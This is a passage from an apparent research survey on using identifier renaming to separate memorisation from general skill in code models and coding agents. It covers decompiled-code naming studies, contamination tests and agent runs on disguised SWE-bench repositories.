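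It remains plausible that models infer names from the operations left in the code. A model that sees a value increase by 1 inside a loop can propose `count` without following every use of the variable. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* offers some support for this. It found traces of such variable behaviour in the internal activity of five open models. The researchers trained classifiers on that activity to detect roles such as accumulating a total. When they edited a program so that a variable no longer had its role, the classifiers scored the original higher than the edited version in 81–88% of pairs.

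However, the same classifiers still assigned the old role to 68–71% of the edited variables. The programs also kept the links between uses of the same variable, which are normally needed to recognise an accumulator. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model can recognise these roles in scrambled code.

Some of the names could also come from general naming habits the model has learned, rather than from memorised examples. Many C functions take a list and its length, so `arr` and `count` are reasonable guesses for two such parameters even if the model can't make sense of the rest of the code. The chance baseline corrects for using the same names everywhere, but not for matching familiar names to familiar code patterns.

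With the textbook functions, a model might still recognise a famous algorithm from its loop and operations, which scrambling doesn't change, and recall the usual names from memory. Removing links and prefixes would make no difference whether the model did this or worked out the names from the operations, so the results on these functions can't distinguish the two.

Asjad suggests, but didn't test, a fourth version that keeps the names and changes the operations. In the decompiled loan function shown earlier, a tester could replace `iVar1 + 1` with `iVar1 * 2`. A model that still called the variable `count` would probably be relying on common naming patterns or on the function's familiar structure.

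Comparing the two sets of functions doesn't settle the question either. At the two optimisation levels used for both sets, Sonnet's names improved on Ghidra's by 0.144 on the textbook functions and by 0.077 on the new ones. Memory could produce this difference, but both tests Asjad chose in advance gave p-values of about 0.08, so he treats the result as undecided. He also wrote the new functions himself while expecting models to do worse on them, and may have unintentionally chosen names that were harder to guess. Asking people to guess the names in both sets from each function's behaviour could check this, but he didn't do so. For any replication, he recommends that someone who doesn't know the hypothesis write the new functions.

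The results also don't show that models ignore the names in their input. In Guzmán Lorenzo's deobfuscation tests, a model kept misleading words such as `attraction` even after a warning. Ghidra's placeholders contain no such words, so removing them takes away much less that could influence a model.

### Errors that a fixed plan did not prevent

Asjad's first attempt at scrambling was consistent renaming, which kept every link, but a full draft of the paper presented the result as the effect of destroying the links. The mistake was found when an outside reader went through a near-final draft and Asjad measured the share of surviving links. The corrected experiment supported his claim about the new functions, but he had to drop one about the textbook functions.

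An outside reading also revealed an error in the chance baseline. Asjad originally compared true names with unrelated true names, which gave a baseline of 0.311 for the new functions, so Sonnet's score of 0.309 looked like chance. The correct baseline, built from Sonnet's own names, is 0.237. Neither setting the analysis plan in advance nor repeating the calculations could catch these errors, because both would reproduce the wrong comparison.

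The plan itself contained an impossible requirement. It called for a p-value below 0.05 from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on five functions. This test ranks the differences by size and checks whether those in one direction outweigh those in the other. The clearest possible result is for every difference to point the same way, which would happen by chance with probability

p = 2 ÷ 2ⁿ

where n is the number of functions. For five functions, p is 2 ÷ 32, or 0.0625, so no effect could have met the requirement, however large. Six functions would bring the minimum down to about 0.031.

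Asjad extended the test to 12 functions per set and then to all of them. With 12, the prefixes seemed to help Sonnet in both sets, by 0.054 on the textbook functions (p = 0.021) and 0.031 on the new ones (p = 0.034). With all the functions, the estimates fell to −0.005 on the 25 textbook functions (p = 0.65) and 0.019 on the new ones (p = 0.123), and neither was statistically significant.

Rankings based on small samples have a similar problem. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) ranked eight models by how consistently they extracted a prompt's structure, using at most 22 prompts per model. When Sarkar repeatedly resampled the prompts, the last-place model stayed last in 99% of resamples, but each of the top two kept its place in only 68%.

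Asjad reran the work on the new functions because a file-handling accident had destroyed the original outputs. The inputs were identical, and the rerun led to the same conclusion on every hypothesis. But with 12 functions, the smallest detectable effect rose 44%, from 0.039 to 0.056. He therefore claims 0.056 rather than the 0.047 from the full set of 20 functions, which he has measured only once.

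Other evaluations also vary between identical runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) repeated tests of coding agents ten times and found that scores differed even with random sampling turned off. The researchers warn that a gain of 3 percentage points in a single run could be due to chance. Rerunning Asjad's test cost only $1.19 in model calls, and his whole study cost $6.06. A more precise result would mainly require testing more functions.

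The test of whether the improved code still worked also had faults. At first, Sonnet's versions seemed to pass about 20 percentage points less often than Ghidra's. That gap seemed implausibly large to Asjad, which led him to find two faults in the program that reassembled the code for testing. It couldn't find functions that Sonnet had renamed, and some of Sonnet's comments broke it, although the prompt had asked for both renaming and comments. After he fixed these faults, 77 of Ghidra's 125 versions passed, compared with 75 of Sonnet's.

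He had also planned to use a tool called codealign to check whether two functions behave the same, but he had not first tried it on Ghidra's output. For example, on a five-line loop that finds a greatest common divisor, codealign matched all six instructions without optimisation and none with heavy optimisation, although both decompiled versions were correct. As a result, he could no longer test three of his six hypotheses.

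### A larger gain from the model judge

To check the readability scores, Asjad had one volunteer who didn't know the hypotheses rate 20 pairs of functions, then compared the ratings with Claude Haiku 4.5's. The table gives the average usefulness ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Judge | Ghidra's version | Sonnet's version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | 3.00 | 4.25 | 1.25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.30 | 4.75 | 3.45 |

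The volunteer and the model judge both usually preferred Sonnet's version, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.77, but the gain from refinement was 2.8 times as large in the model's ratings as in the volunteer's. Most of the disagreement was about Ghidra's code, which the volunteer found moderately useful and the model rated almost as low as possible. Comparing only the rankings would have missed this disagreement. Studies that use a model judge may therefore exaggerate how much refinement helps.

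The volunteer's ratings are a weak standard, however, because he had no experience of reverse engineering, and when he rated four pairs a second time, only a quarter of his ratings were the same. People also disagree about code readability in general. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed nine computer science students' ratings of 124 pieces of Java code. The students' agreement was 0.23 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Having several experienced reverse engineers rate the same pairs would give a better estimate of the gain.

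## Separating memorised programs from general skill

A lower score on renamed code doesn't show that a model memorised the original, because the new names may have removed information, been unfamiliar to the model or interfered with the grading. A steady score doesn't rule out memorisation either, because a model may recognise a program by its structure, which renaming leaves unchanged. Bisharat and colleagues tested for a link between memorisation and failure on renamed TLA⁺ code. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 the first 40% of published files and measured how closely the models' continuations matched the rest. The results didn't predict which tasks the models failed after renaming.

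A tester needs more evidence to identify memorisation, such as an answer the model would be unlikely to give if it hadn't memorised the program, or a comparison with its results on programs it hasn't seen.

### Changing the input

One approach is to keep the program and change its input so that a remembered answer is wrong. Le and colleagues did this with the programs from their output-prediction test, using GPT-4o to write new inputs that lead to different outputs. They then dropped programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true and false, because a wrong answer could easily match the old output by luck. The table shows how many times three of the models gave the old output for a new input on the competition programs.

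| Model | Original names | Look-alike strings | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the classes, GPT-4o gave one old output with the original names and DeepSeek V3 gave two, but neither gave any after renaming. Le and colleagues conclude that variable names prompt models to recall memorised answers.

The counts are small, and the strength of the evidence depends on whether the same programs were involved each time, which the paper doesn't report. With look-alike strings, GPT-4o gave old outputs on 5 programs. If all 5 were among the original 13, the exact version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.008. If none were, it gives about 0.1. The fall from 13 to 2 is significant either way, but Llama 4 Maverick's fall from 9 to 5 is not significant in either case.

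A model can also give an old output without remembering it. Suppose the old inputs to the fee function were 4, 2 and 15, which return 8, and the new ones are 4, 2 and 6, which return 6. A model that overlooks the cap will answer 8 both times. Running the same test on newly written programs would show how often models make such mistakes.

Remembered outputs don't explain the losses in the main test very well. Misleading names reduced the number of times GPT-4o gave an old output from 13 to 2, but lowered its accuracy on the original inputs by only 0.6 points. GPT-4o may have worked out the answers it no longer recalled. DeepSeek V3 never gave an old output on the competition programs, yet look-alike strings lowered its accuracy there by 7.5 points.

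Counting old outputs is still more informative than measuring accuracy on new inputs, which may fall simply because the new inputs are harder.

### Comparing familiar and held-out programs

Many tasks, such as summarisation, have no input to change. For these, a tester can compare programs the model probably saw in training with held-out items, which are test items written or published after the model was trained. The tester gives the model both sets before and after renaming. These scores are invented:

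| Programs | Original names | Renamed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 80 | 68 | 12 |
| Held-out | 62 | 58 | 4 |

Renaming lowers the score by 4 points on the held-out programs, which the model can't have memorised, so some of the loss isn't due to memory of particular programs. The score on familiar programs falls by 8 points more, and this extra loss is the evidence for memorisation. Statisticians call this calculation a difference in differences. The 18-point gap between the scores before renaming is weaker evidence, because the held-out programs may just be harder.

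The calculation assumes that renaming would have lowered scores by the same amount on both sets if the model had seen neither. That would be wrong if, for example, the familiar programs had more descriptive names. The tester should therefore match the sets on task, length, kind of names and number of names changed, and grade them the same way.

Different starting scores also complicate the comparison. The held-out programs lost 4 of 62 points, or about 6.5% of their score. The same proportional loss from a starting score of 80 would be 5.2 points, which leaves an extra loss of 6.8 instead of 8. Testing an older model whose training ended before either set was published is a useful check. If the sets are well matched, that model should show no extra loss.

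The extra loss is also harder to measure than a single drop. If each set has 200 programs and each drop has a standard error of 3.3 points, as in the earlier paired example, the 95% interval for the extra loss runs from about −1 to 17 points.

*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* does not need matched sets in its main test because it compares each function only with altered versions of itself. One test of coding agents on renamed repositories uses held-out issues.

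De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, compared real Java faults from Defects4J, which is old and widely used, with faults from GitBug-Java, which date from January to October 2023. They replaced names in the code with synonyms and made small structural changes, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. They asked for a repair ten times per version. The table gives the percentage of requests that produced at least one repair that passed the tests, and the last column is the loss on Defects4J minus the loss on GitBug-Java.

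| Model | Defects4J, original | Defects4J, rewritten | GitBug-Java, original | GitBug-Java, rewritten | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 72.4 | 68.1 | 68.4 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 61.9 | 50.6 | 52.4 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.2 | 51.4 | 55.3 | 46.7 | −2.9 |

The results for two of the three models fit the memory explanation, but the newer set is too small to settle the matter. The researchers counted only faults that a model had repaired at least once in the original code, which left 37 for Claude, 17 for GPT-4o and 15 for GPT-4o-mini. The models could also have seen the newer faults in training, because the paper puts the end of their training data at October or November 2023. Renaming alone rarely had a significant effect, so most of the losses can't be attributed to names.

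De Koning and colleagues also measured how familiar the original code was to four open models, using the average surprise per token. The repair rate fell most on the most familiar fifth of the faults, as the memory explanation predicts. But for three of the models, the drop grew again on the least familiar code, where the researchers think the models were uncertain and easily disrupted. The abstract describes a strong correlation between familiarity and the drop in repair rate, but the researchers calculated it only for the more familiar half of the faults, where it ranges from 0.17 to 0.40. Repair rates also fell most on the faults the models had repaired most reliably, where there was the most room for a drop. If those faults were also the most familiar, that could account for some of the correlation.

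### Controlling what the model has seen

Bisharat and colleagues avoided most of the problem of matching familiar tasks with new ones by controlling part of the training. They trained two copies of each model on different halves of the tasks, so each task was in the familiar set for one copy and the new set for the other.

When answers were graded by behaviour, training on a task raised Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's score by 7.6 points with the original names and by 4.2 points after renaming. Renaming lowered the score by about 8.2 points on tasks that a copy of the model had trained on and by 4.9 points on the others. About 60% of the drop on trained tasks therefore also occurred without memory of the task, but an evaluator who tested only those tasks might have attributed all of it to memory. The drop was larger on trained tasks by 3.3 points for Qwen (95% interval −0.2 to 7.3) and by 3.6 points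 for Gemma 4 31B (−0.9 to 8.2), so neither difference is clearly different from zero.

The memorisation was clear when the researchers used a more sensitive measure, the probability that each copy of the model assigned to a task's human-written specification. Training on a task raised this probability, and renaming removed about half of the gain. For Qwen, the gain shrank on all 110 tasks. It still shrank on most tasks when the researchers counted only the text outside the renamed identifiers, such as keywords and operators, so the original names had also helped the model recall the surrounding text.

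The other half of the gain remained after renaming. The extra loss on familiar programs, compared with held-out ones, therefore measures only the memorisation that depends on names and will usually underestimate the total.

These models were trained on each specification three times, together with the description used in the test. In ordinary contamination, the training data would more often include only the public file. Copies trained on the files alone showed no measurable gain in correctness, though their scores were too low for this to be strong evidence.

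### Sensitivity to small changes

Outsiders can rarely control a model's training or find out exactly what it contained. Djiré and colleagues tried to detect memorisation without that information, in eight open models and 19 datasets. They made five increasingly altered versions of each prompt. For prompts that contain code, they gave random names to more and more of the variables. For written instructions, a small model paraphrased the text. They asked for three answers to each version and calculated

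sensitivity = the largest value of (mⱼ − mⱼ₊₁)

where mⱼ is the average performance at level j of alteration. Suppose a model's performance goes 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.40, 0.38, 0.35 as the changes increase. Its sensitivity is 0.46, because of the sudden fall in the middle. A steady decline from 0.90 to 0.35 in five equal steps gives only 0.11, although the total loss is the same.

The score measures memorisation only if performance on memorised examples collapses suddenly while performance based on learned regularities declines gradually. Djiré and colleagues illustrate this assumption with GPT-4o. As they altered the text, its completions of a Shakespeare poem broke down abruptly, while its completions of a recent BBC article worsened slowly. But poor learning can also make a model sensitive to changes in the text. The score is also noisy, because a few unlucky answers can cause a large fall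 at one step, and taking the largest of five falls tends to select such accidents.

StarCoder's results partly support the method. Its developers included the programming problems from the APPS benchmark in its training data, and its sensitivity on APPS was about 0.8, far above the other models'. But the training data also included CodeContest, another tested benchmark, and the paper reports no similar gap there.

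The results for Defects4J are harder to interpret. Its sensitivity was between 0.2 and 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for the other repair benchmarks, which Djiré and colleagues take as a sign that models may have generalised from Defects4J. De Koning and colleagues suspected memorisation on the same benchmark. The two groups differ on the cause, but their measurements are compatible, because Djiré and colleagues changed only variable names in the code, and De Koning and colleagues also found that renaming alone usually had little effect. Djiré and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen many copies of a program may tolerate small changes and still be relying on memory. If so, the most heavily copied benchmarks could have the lowest sensitivity even when models have memorised them.

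### Planting copies in the training data

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch to study memorisation. Some models saw only ordinary web text. Others saw the same text with passages, biographies and test questions added. They randomly chose how many times to add each one, from 0 to 256, so the questions a model saw were no easier on average than those it didn't. The models are small, with 1 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the added texts are in English, not code.

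For the models trained on the smaller amount of text, a single copy of a question was enough to raise accuracy on three of the tests. The gains mostly didn't carry over to other questions from the same test, which suggests that the models had memorised particular answers rather than learned the task.

Some gains also disappeared when the format changed. WinoGrande asks which of two options fills a blank in a sentence. When Wei and colleagues added these questions to the training data as multiple choice but tested them as sentences to complete, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. A model trained on reworded questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, also failed to answer the original versions. By contrast, models trained on reworded biographies could still supply personal details about the people in them. Whether a model can still recall something after the wording changes therefore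 depends on what it has stored, and renaming code may or may not prevent recall.

The experiments also show that a model doesn't retain everything in its training data. Texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training left no measurable memory by the end, and the same number of copies of a text left a weaker memory when the rest of the training data was five times larger. A set of programs from the training data may therefore include many that the model has not retained, which would make the extra loss from renaming smaller.

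### Copies that share no names

A training example can help with a test item without sharing its names or wording. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call such examples semantic duplicates in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. For example, one problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks, is to write a function that flattens a list containing other lists. The published training data for the language model Olmo 3 contains a function that does the same job with different names and a different method.

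The researchers searched Olmo 3's later training data and a 1% sample of its initial training data. They found semantic duplicates for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming-competition site. Their definition of a duplicate is broad, since it includes training examples that solve a more general problem. Many programmers have also written functions as basic as those in MBPP. Standard filters caught almost none of the duplicates. Together they removed 0.57% of those for MBPP, and one filter that can match code with different names removed 0.21%.

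Renaming the identifiers in a test item does little to rule out memorisation of equivalent programs that already use other names. Held-out items don't rule it out either, because an item published last month may have had equivalents online for years.

Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect by training Olmo 3 further on either exact copies of half the MBPP problems or new problems with the same underlying logic. They then tested the model on both halves of MBPP and on HumanEval, a similar benchmark. The table gives accuracy in percent.

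| Further training | Trained half | Other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

Exact copies mainly helped with the problems the model had trained on, as one would expect from memorisation. Semantic duplicates helped about equally on both halves and also raised the HumanEval score, which looks more like the result of learning a general pattern. Each score has a standard error of more than 3 points, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

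The researchers call a gain shallow when it extends to other items in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. They found this pattern on MuSR, a reasoning test. They trained three models on data containing semantic duplicates of half the test items, at the rate they estimated for real training data (about 4 in 10,000 examples for each test item). On the other half, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher than the same models did after clean training. Comparing the two halves would miss much of this effect, because training raised the scores on both. A second benchmark on a related subject would help, provided the model can score well above chance on it. The one they used for MuSR was too hard for Olmo 3.

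### Planning puzzles with disguised names

Researchers use the same kind of disguise outside programming. PlanBench, a set of planning tests, includes Mystery Blocksworld, a group of block-stacking puzzles in which unrelated words replace the usual terms. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* that GPT-5.4 solved 33.3% of these puzzles without extra tools and Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.0%. A high score shows that a model can cope with the disguise, but measuring how much the disguise lowers its score requires undisguised versions of the same puzzles.

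In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) compared original and renamed versions of newly generated Blocksworld puzzles. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0% when they renamed all the terms describing the blocks' state, although the shortest solutions were the same. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used 360 new and much harder tasks from eight kinds of puzzle. Replacing the names with random strings reduced the number of tasks solved from 205 to 152 for GPT-5 and from 245 to 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because the tasks were new, memorised solutions are unlikely to explain these losses.

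In its written reasoning, Gemini often recognised four of the eight kinds of puzzle from their structure, including Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes around a grid. After renaming, it solved 7 fewer tasks of those four kinds (97 instead of 104) and 7 fewer of the others (134 instead of 141). Recognising a puzzle therefore didn't clearly reduce the effect of renaming.

### A difference of degree

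Recognising Sokoban without its names falls between recalling a stored solution and reasoning with no help from earlier examples. Djiré and colleagues therefore describe memorisation and generalisation as a spectrum. *TRACER* (2026), a method for detecting contamination in code, also uses grades of overlap instead of a yes-or-no label, ranging from tasks with interchangeable solutions, through tasks that share the same core method, to unrelated tasks.

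The fee function could fall anywhere on this scale. A model may have seen the exact function, a hospital's dose calculation with the same arithmetic, or thousands of programs that cap an amount. Any of these would help it predict that `late_fee(10, 2, 15)` returns 15. Only recalling the exact function is clearly memorisation, and most people would call drawing on thousands of similar programs knowing how to program.

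How much overlap matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A company choosing a model for its billing code has little reason to mind that the model has seen many capped charges, because the company's programs will contain more of them. But this is a problem for someone who wants to use the benchmark score to predict how the model will handle an unfamiliar kind of program.

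## Testing coding agents on renamed repositories

Most renaming tests give the model the relevant code directly. A coding agent instead starts with a repository (the folder that holds a whole project) and a description of a problem, and has to find the relevant code itself. The model writes a command, a program runs it and returns the output, and the model chooses its next command. It can search files, run code, make edits and check them with tests.

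An agent with these abilities can recover some of the information that renaming removes, for example by running `func0` to see what it does. But it first has to find `func0` among thousands of functions. Suppose a customer complains that a billing program charges late fees above the legal limit. The agent could find the function by searching for "late_fee" if the code had its original names, but with placeholders it may have to read much of the project, though it may still fix the fault. A tester therefore has to record both whether the agent succeeded and how much work it did.

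Agents often need very little searching on familiar benchmarks. In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved. It may have remembered the projects or followed names in the task description. *Neurosymbolic Repo-level Code Localization* (2026) calls such names "cheat sheets" because an agent can find the code by matching words, without reasoning about what the code does.

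### Four ways to disguise a repository

Chen and colleagues built SchrodingerRepo, the tool that renames `QuerySet` to `LedgerSuite`, to measure how much agents depend on familiar code. They used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, each of which starts from a reported issue. The tool makes four kinds of change:

| Level | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The wording of the issue description | What the fix has to achieve |
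| 2 | The project's own names, including files and folders | The code that runs |
| 3 | The order of functions and classes within a file | The content of each one |
| 4 | The way the code near the fault is written | Its behaviour, including the fault |

Level 2 uses the translator described earlier, which turns a search for `LedgerSuite` into a search for `QuerySet` in the original files. The translator also changes the names in the issue description, so the agent can still search for any name the description mentions. But the agent can no longer rely on its earlier knowledge of the project, such as which file in Django, a web framework, defines `QuerySet`.

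Levels 3 and 4 change the working code itself. To reorder a file, the tool finds which definitions must come before others, such as a class before the classes that extend it, and then picks a random order that meets these constraints. For level 4, a model rewrites the code around the fault but leaves the fault in place. To reduce computation, Chen and colleagues applied both levels only to code involved in the original fix.

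They then ran each project's tests, as Mahmud and colleagues did, to confirm that the rewrite hadn't accidentally repaired the fault or broken anything else. Reviewers also compared 100 random tasks at each level with the originals. After the agent finished, the tool converted its edits back to the original names and graded them with the benchmark's usual tests.

### Lower scores and longer searches

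All the models used mini-swe-agent, a simple program that lets a model run commands. Chen and colleagues disguised each task in three ways and averaged the results. The table gives pass@1 in percent.

| Version | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6 | 46.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 |
| Reworded description | 44.6 | 46.8 | 70.8 | – |
| New names | 37.2 | 40.4 | 66.8 | – |
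| Reordered code | 43.0 | 43.4 | 72.0 | – |
| Rewritten code | 43.4 | 44.6 | 70.0 | – |
| All four changes | 36.2 | 35.6 | 66.8 | 42.3 |

The four changes together lowered scores by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Gemini had the largest drop, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of contamination. Among the models that attempted all 500 tasks, the largest drop was 11.2 points.

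Renaming lowered scores more than any other single change, by 6.0 to 7.4 points, a statistically significant drop for all three models. The comparison is somewhat biased toward this result, because renaming affected the whole project while reordering and rewriting affected only a small part of it. The share of the total loss due to renaming varied by model. Renaming alone lowered DeepSeek's score as much as all four changes together, while it accounted for 6.4 of the 11.2 points that GPT-5.4-mini lost.

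These are small or older models, so the results may not apply to the strongest agents. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of a different set of 642 tasks.

The disguise also made the agents work much harder:

| Model | Actions per task, original | Actions, all four changes | Input tokens, original | Input tokens, all four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
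| GPT-5.1 | 20.5 | 33.1 | 178,000 | 466,000 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.3 | 19.8 | 66,000 | 234,000 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 46.2 | 99.8 | 1,047,000 | 3,702,000 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 51.0 | 92.4 | 1,142,000 | 2,695,000 |

Tokens grew faster than actions because the model receives the earlier conversation again at every step. If each action adds t tokens, then a run of n actions uses roughly

total input tokens = t × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

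With 1,000 tokens per action, 10 actions use 55,000 tokens and 20 use 210,000, so doubling the actions nearly quadruples the number of tokens. Much of this text is code the agent has opened. *SWE-Pruner* (2026) found that reading files accounted for 76.1% of the tokens when Claude Sonnet 4.5 used mini-swe-agent on SWE-bench Verified.

Most of the extra actions (81.6% for GPT-5.4-mini and 83.6% for DeepSeek) were exploration, meaning moving around the project, searching, reading, and running short pieces of code to see what they do. GPT-5.4-mini mostly read files and searched text, while DeepSeek more often ran code. DeepSeek lost 8% of its original score and GPT-5.4-mini lost 24%. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that exploring more makes an agent less dependent on familiar names. But DeepSeek also started with a much higher score, so it may simply be better at these tasks.

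In one Django task, the agent had to fix a bug that made Django overwrite a user-written method with a name of the form `get_FOO_display`. With the original names, the agent searched the right folder almost at once and finished in 37 actions. In the disguised version, where the folder `django/db/models/fields` had become `storage_engine/object_models/entries`, it took 217 actions to submit the same fix. It listed folders and searched widely before it found the right code, then read nearby code and tests and set up a small reproduction of the bug. Part of the extra effort therefore went into confirming what the code did.

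These names still have meanings, so SchrodingerRepo doesn't test meaningless names. `storage_engine` fairly describes a folder of database code, but `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting rather than database queries. The scheme mixes near-synonyms with words that could mislead, and the scores don't show how much each contributed or what effect placeholders would have.

The same pattern appeared when agents answered 144 questions about three other projects. With all four changes, GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 70.35 to 65.71 out of 100. DeepSeek's score barely changed, from 72.97 to 72.42, but DeepSeek took 43% more actions.

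A longer search is not by itself evidence that an agent remembered the original project. Li and colleagues kept most names but hid the connections between files by sending imports through chains of intermediate files, moving constants into separate files, and putting decoys beside the file that needed fixing. Across eight models, average success on SWE-bench Verified fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the number of files opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. These changes would slow down anyone, whether or not they knew the project.

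### Familiar projects and new issues

To test directly whether the models had memorized the tasks, Chen and colleagues asked about each task before showing them any code. A model received the task's ID and a small part of the description, then more of the description in each round. Human experts checked whether its answers contained correct details that the prompt hadn't yet revealed. Every model gave such details on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it produced parts of the actual fix or details of the tests.

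A model that reproduces lines of a fix has probably memorized them. Naming the right file is weaker evidence of memorization, because anyone who knows Django could often guess it. *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (Bellam, 2026) used 300 tasks newer than the models it tested. Without access to the code, Qwen3-4B named all the functions that needed changing in 17.7% of cases, compared with 18.7% when it could search the project. Qwen3-32B did so in 20.7% of cases without the code and 32.8% with search. Bellam's explanation is that the task description often names the function. The experts in the SchrodingerRepo study ignored details already in the prompt, which removes the most obvious guesses. Asking the same questions about new issues would have shown how often models still guess correctly.

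Chen and colleagues tested the disguise itself on 110 issues that appeared after the release of GPT-5.4-mini, comparing the original projects with fully disguised versions. The table shows the results alongside those for SWE-bench Verified.

| GPT-5.4-mini | SWE-bench Verified | New issues |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1, original | 46.8% | 17.27% |
| Pass@1, disguised | 35.6% | 17.27% |
| Change in actions | +76% | +8% |
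| Change in input tokens | +255% | +22% |

Scores fell only on the older tasks, which supports the idea that the model had benefited from being familiar with them. If renaming had made every task harder, or if the translator had often broken correct fixes, scores should have fallen on the newer tasks too.

The support is limited, because 17.27% of 110 issues is only 19, and the paper gives no margin of error. The 95% interval would be about plus or minus 6 points if the disguise changed the result on a tenth of the issues, and about 8 points if it changed a fifth. The starting score is also so low that a large proportional loss would be only a few points. GPT-5.4-mini lost 24% of its score on SWE-bench Verified, and the same proportional loss here would be about 4 points, or four or five issues. The test could easily miss a loss of that size, and it covers only one model.

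The difference in effort is more striking than the difference in scores. Before any disguise, the model used more actions on the new issues, 15.8 compared with 11.3, which fits with it having to explore code it didn't know. But the new issues were harder, which could also explain the longer runs.

The fixes for the new issues were written after the model was trained, so it can't have remembered them. If the smaller increase of 8% on these issues is real, names must also help agents find the relevant code. A folder called `fields` is a good place to look for code about fields in any project. The increase may partly be chance, since agents vary a great deal between runs. When Trivedi and Schmitt ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten times on the same task and code, the highest input token count was typically about 2.5 times the lowest.

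New issues can also come from old projects. Chen and colleagues noticed that effort rose more in long-established, widely used projects, whose earlier code the model had probably seen. Knowing where Django's database code is requires a kind of memory that experienced Django developers also have. It is useful for real work on Django but would not help with a company's private billing system.

Trivedi and Schmitt compared tidy and messy versions of six projects, three of them private code that the model could not have seen in training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 91.3% of the tests on the tidy versions and 92.1% on the messy ones. But on the tidy code it used 7.1% fewer input tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. The versions differed in many ways besides naming, so we can't tell from the study how much of the saving came from clear names. It does show that messy code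 can make an agent do more work without lowering its success rate.

### Short names and missing comments

Hrubec and Cito (2026) ran the closest test to one with placeholder names in *Reducing Token Usage of State-in-Context Agents using Minification*. To make repairs cheaper, they removed comments, docstrings, imports and unnecessary spaces from the code that a model reads, and shortened names, for example from `instance` to `i`. GPT-5-mini's input shrank by 42%, and its success rate on SWE-bench Verified fell from 50.0% to 38.0%.

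The system is an agent only in a loose sense, because the model picks files from a list of paths, receives up to 100,000 tokens of their code, and writes a fix without searching or running anything. The paths keep their original names, so the test doesn't show how meaningless names affect a search. The issue description also keeps its original names, so the model may have to work out that `instance` in the description is `i` in the code.

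Hrubec and Cito also tried each change separately, using GPT-4.1 on 100 of the tasks:

| Change | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Comments removed | 45% |
| Docstrings removed | 43% |
| Blank lines removed | 41% |
| Variable names shortened | 38% |
| Function names shortened | 42% |
| Class names shortened | 45% |

Of these changes, shortening variable names lowered the score most. But removing blank lines, which carry no information about the program, lowered it by 5 points, more than removing comments or docstrings did. With 100 tasks, a realistic margin of error is about 9 points either way, so none of these differences is clear. When Hrubec and Cito gave the model a table of the original names, scores with shortened variable, function and class names rose to 43%, 47% and 46%. Each increase is small, but all three scores rose, as one would expect if the lost meaning mattered.

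Renaming barely affected how agents with tools performed on small programs. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 16 Python security puzzles that required recovering a hidden piece of text. They replaced every name with random programming words or random strings. The success rate fell from 98.0% to 97.3%, and the total number of commands rose by only 2%. The puzzles are short, so the agents had little code to search, and in three of them the agent only had to run the program.

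Names mattered more when the researchers cluttered the code with unused loops, conditions and functions and irrelevant comments. Success in the cluttered code was 64.0% with the original names and 55.7% with new ones, a drop of 8.3 points, compared with less than one point in the original code. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 16 puzzles, but the pattern fits the idea that names help an agent decide what to read. Across the whole experiment, 97.9% of failed runs ended because the agent reached its limit of 200,000 tokens, and very few because it submitted a wrong answer. A score after renaming can therefore depend on how much searching the tester allows.

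Removing comments and renaming code had no clear combined effect in *AgentXploit* (2026), where a security-testing agent succeeded in 43 of 60 runs before the changes and 41 after.

### Comparing patches with the original fix

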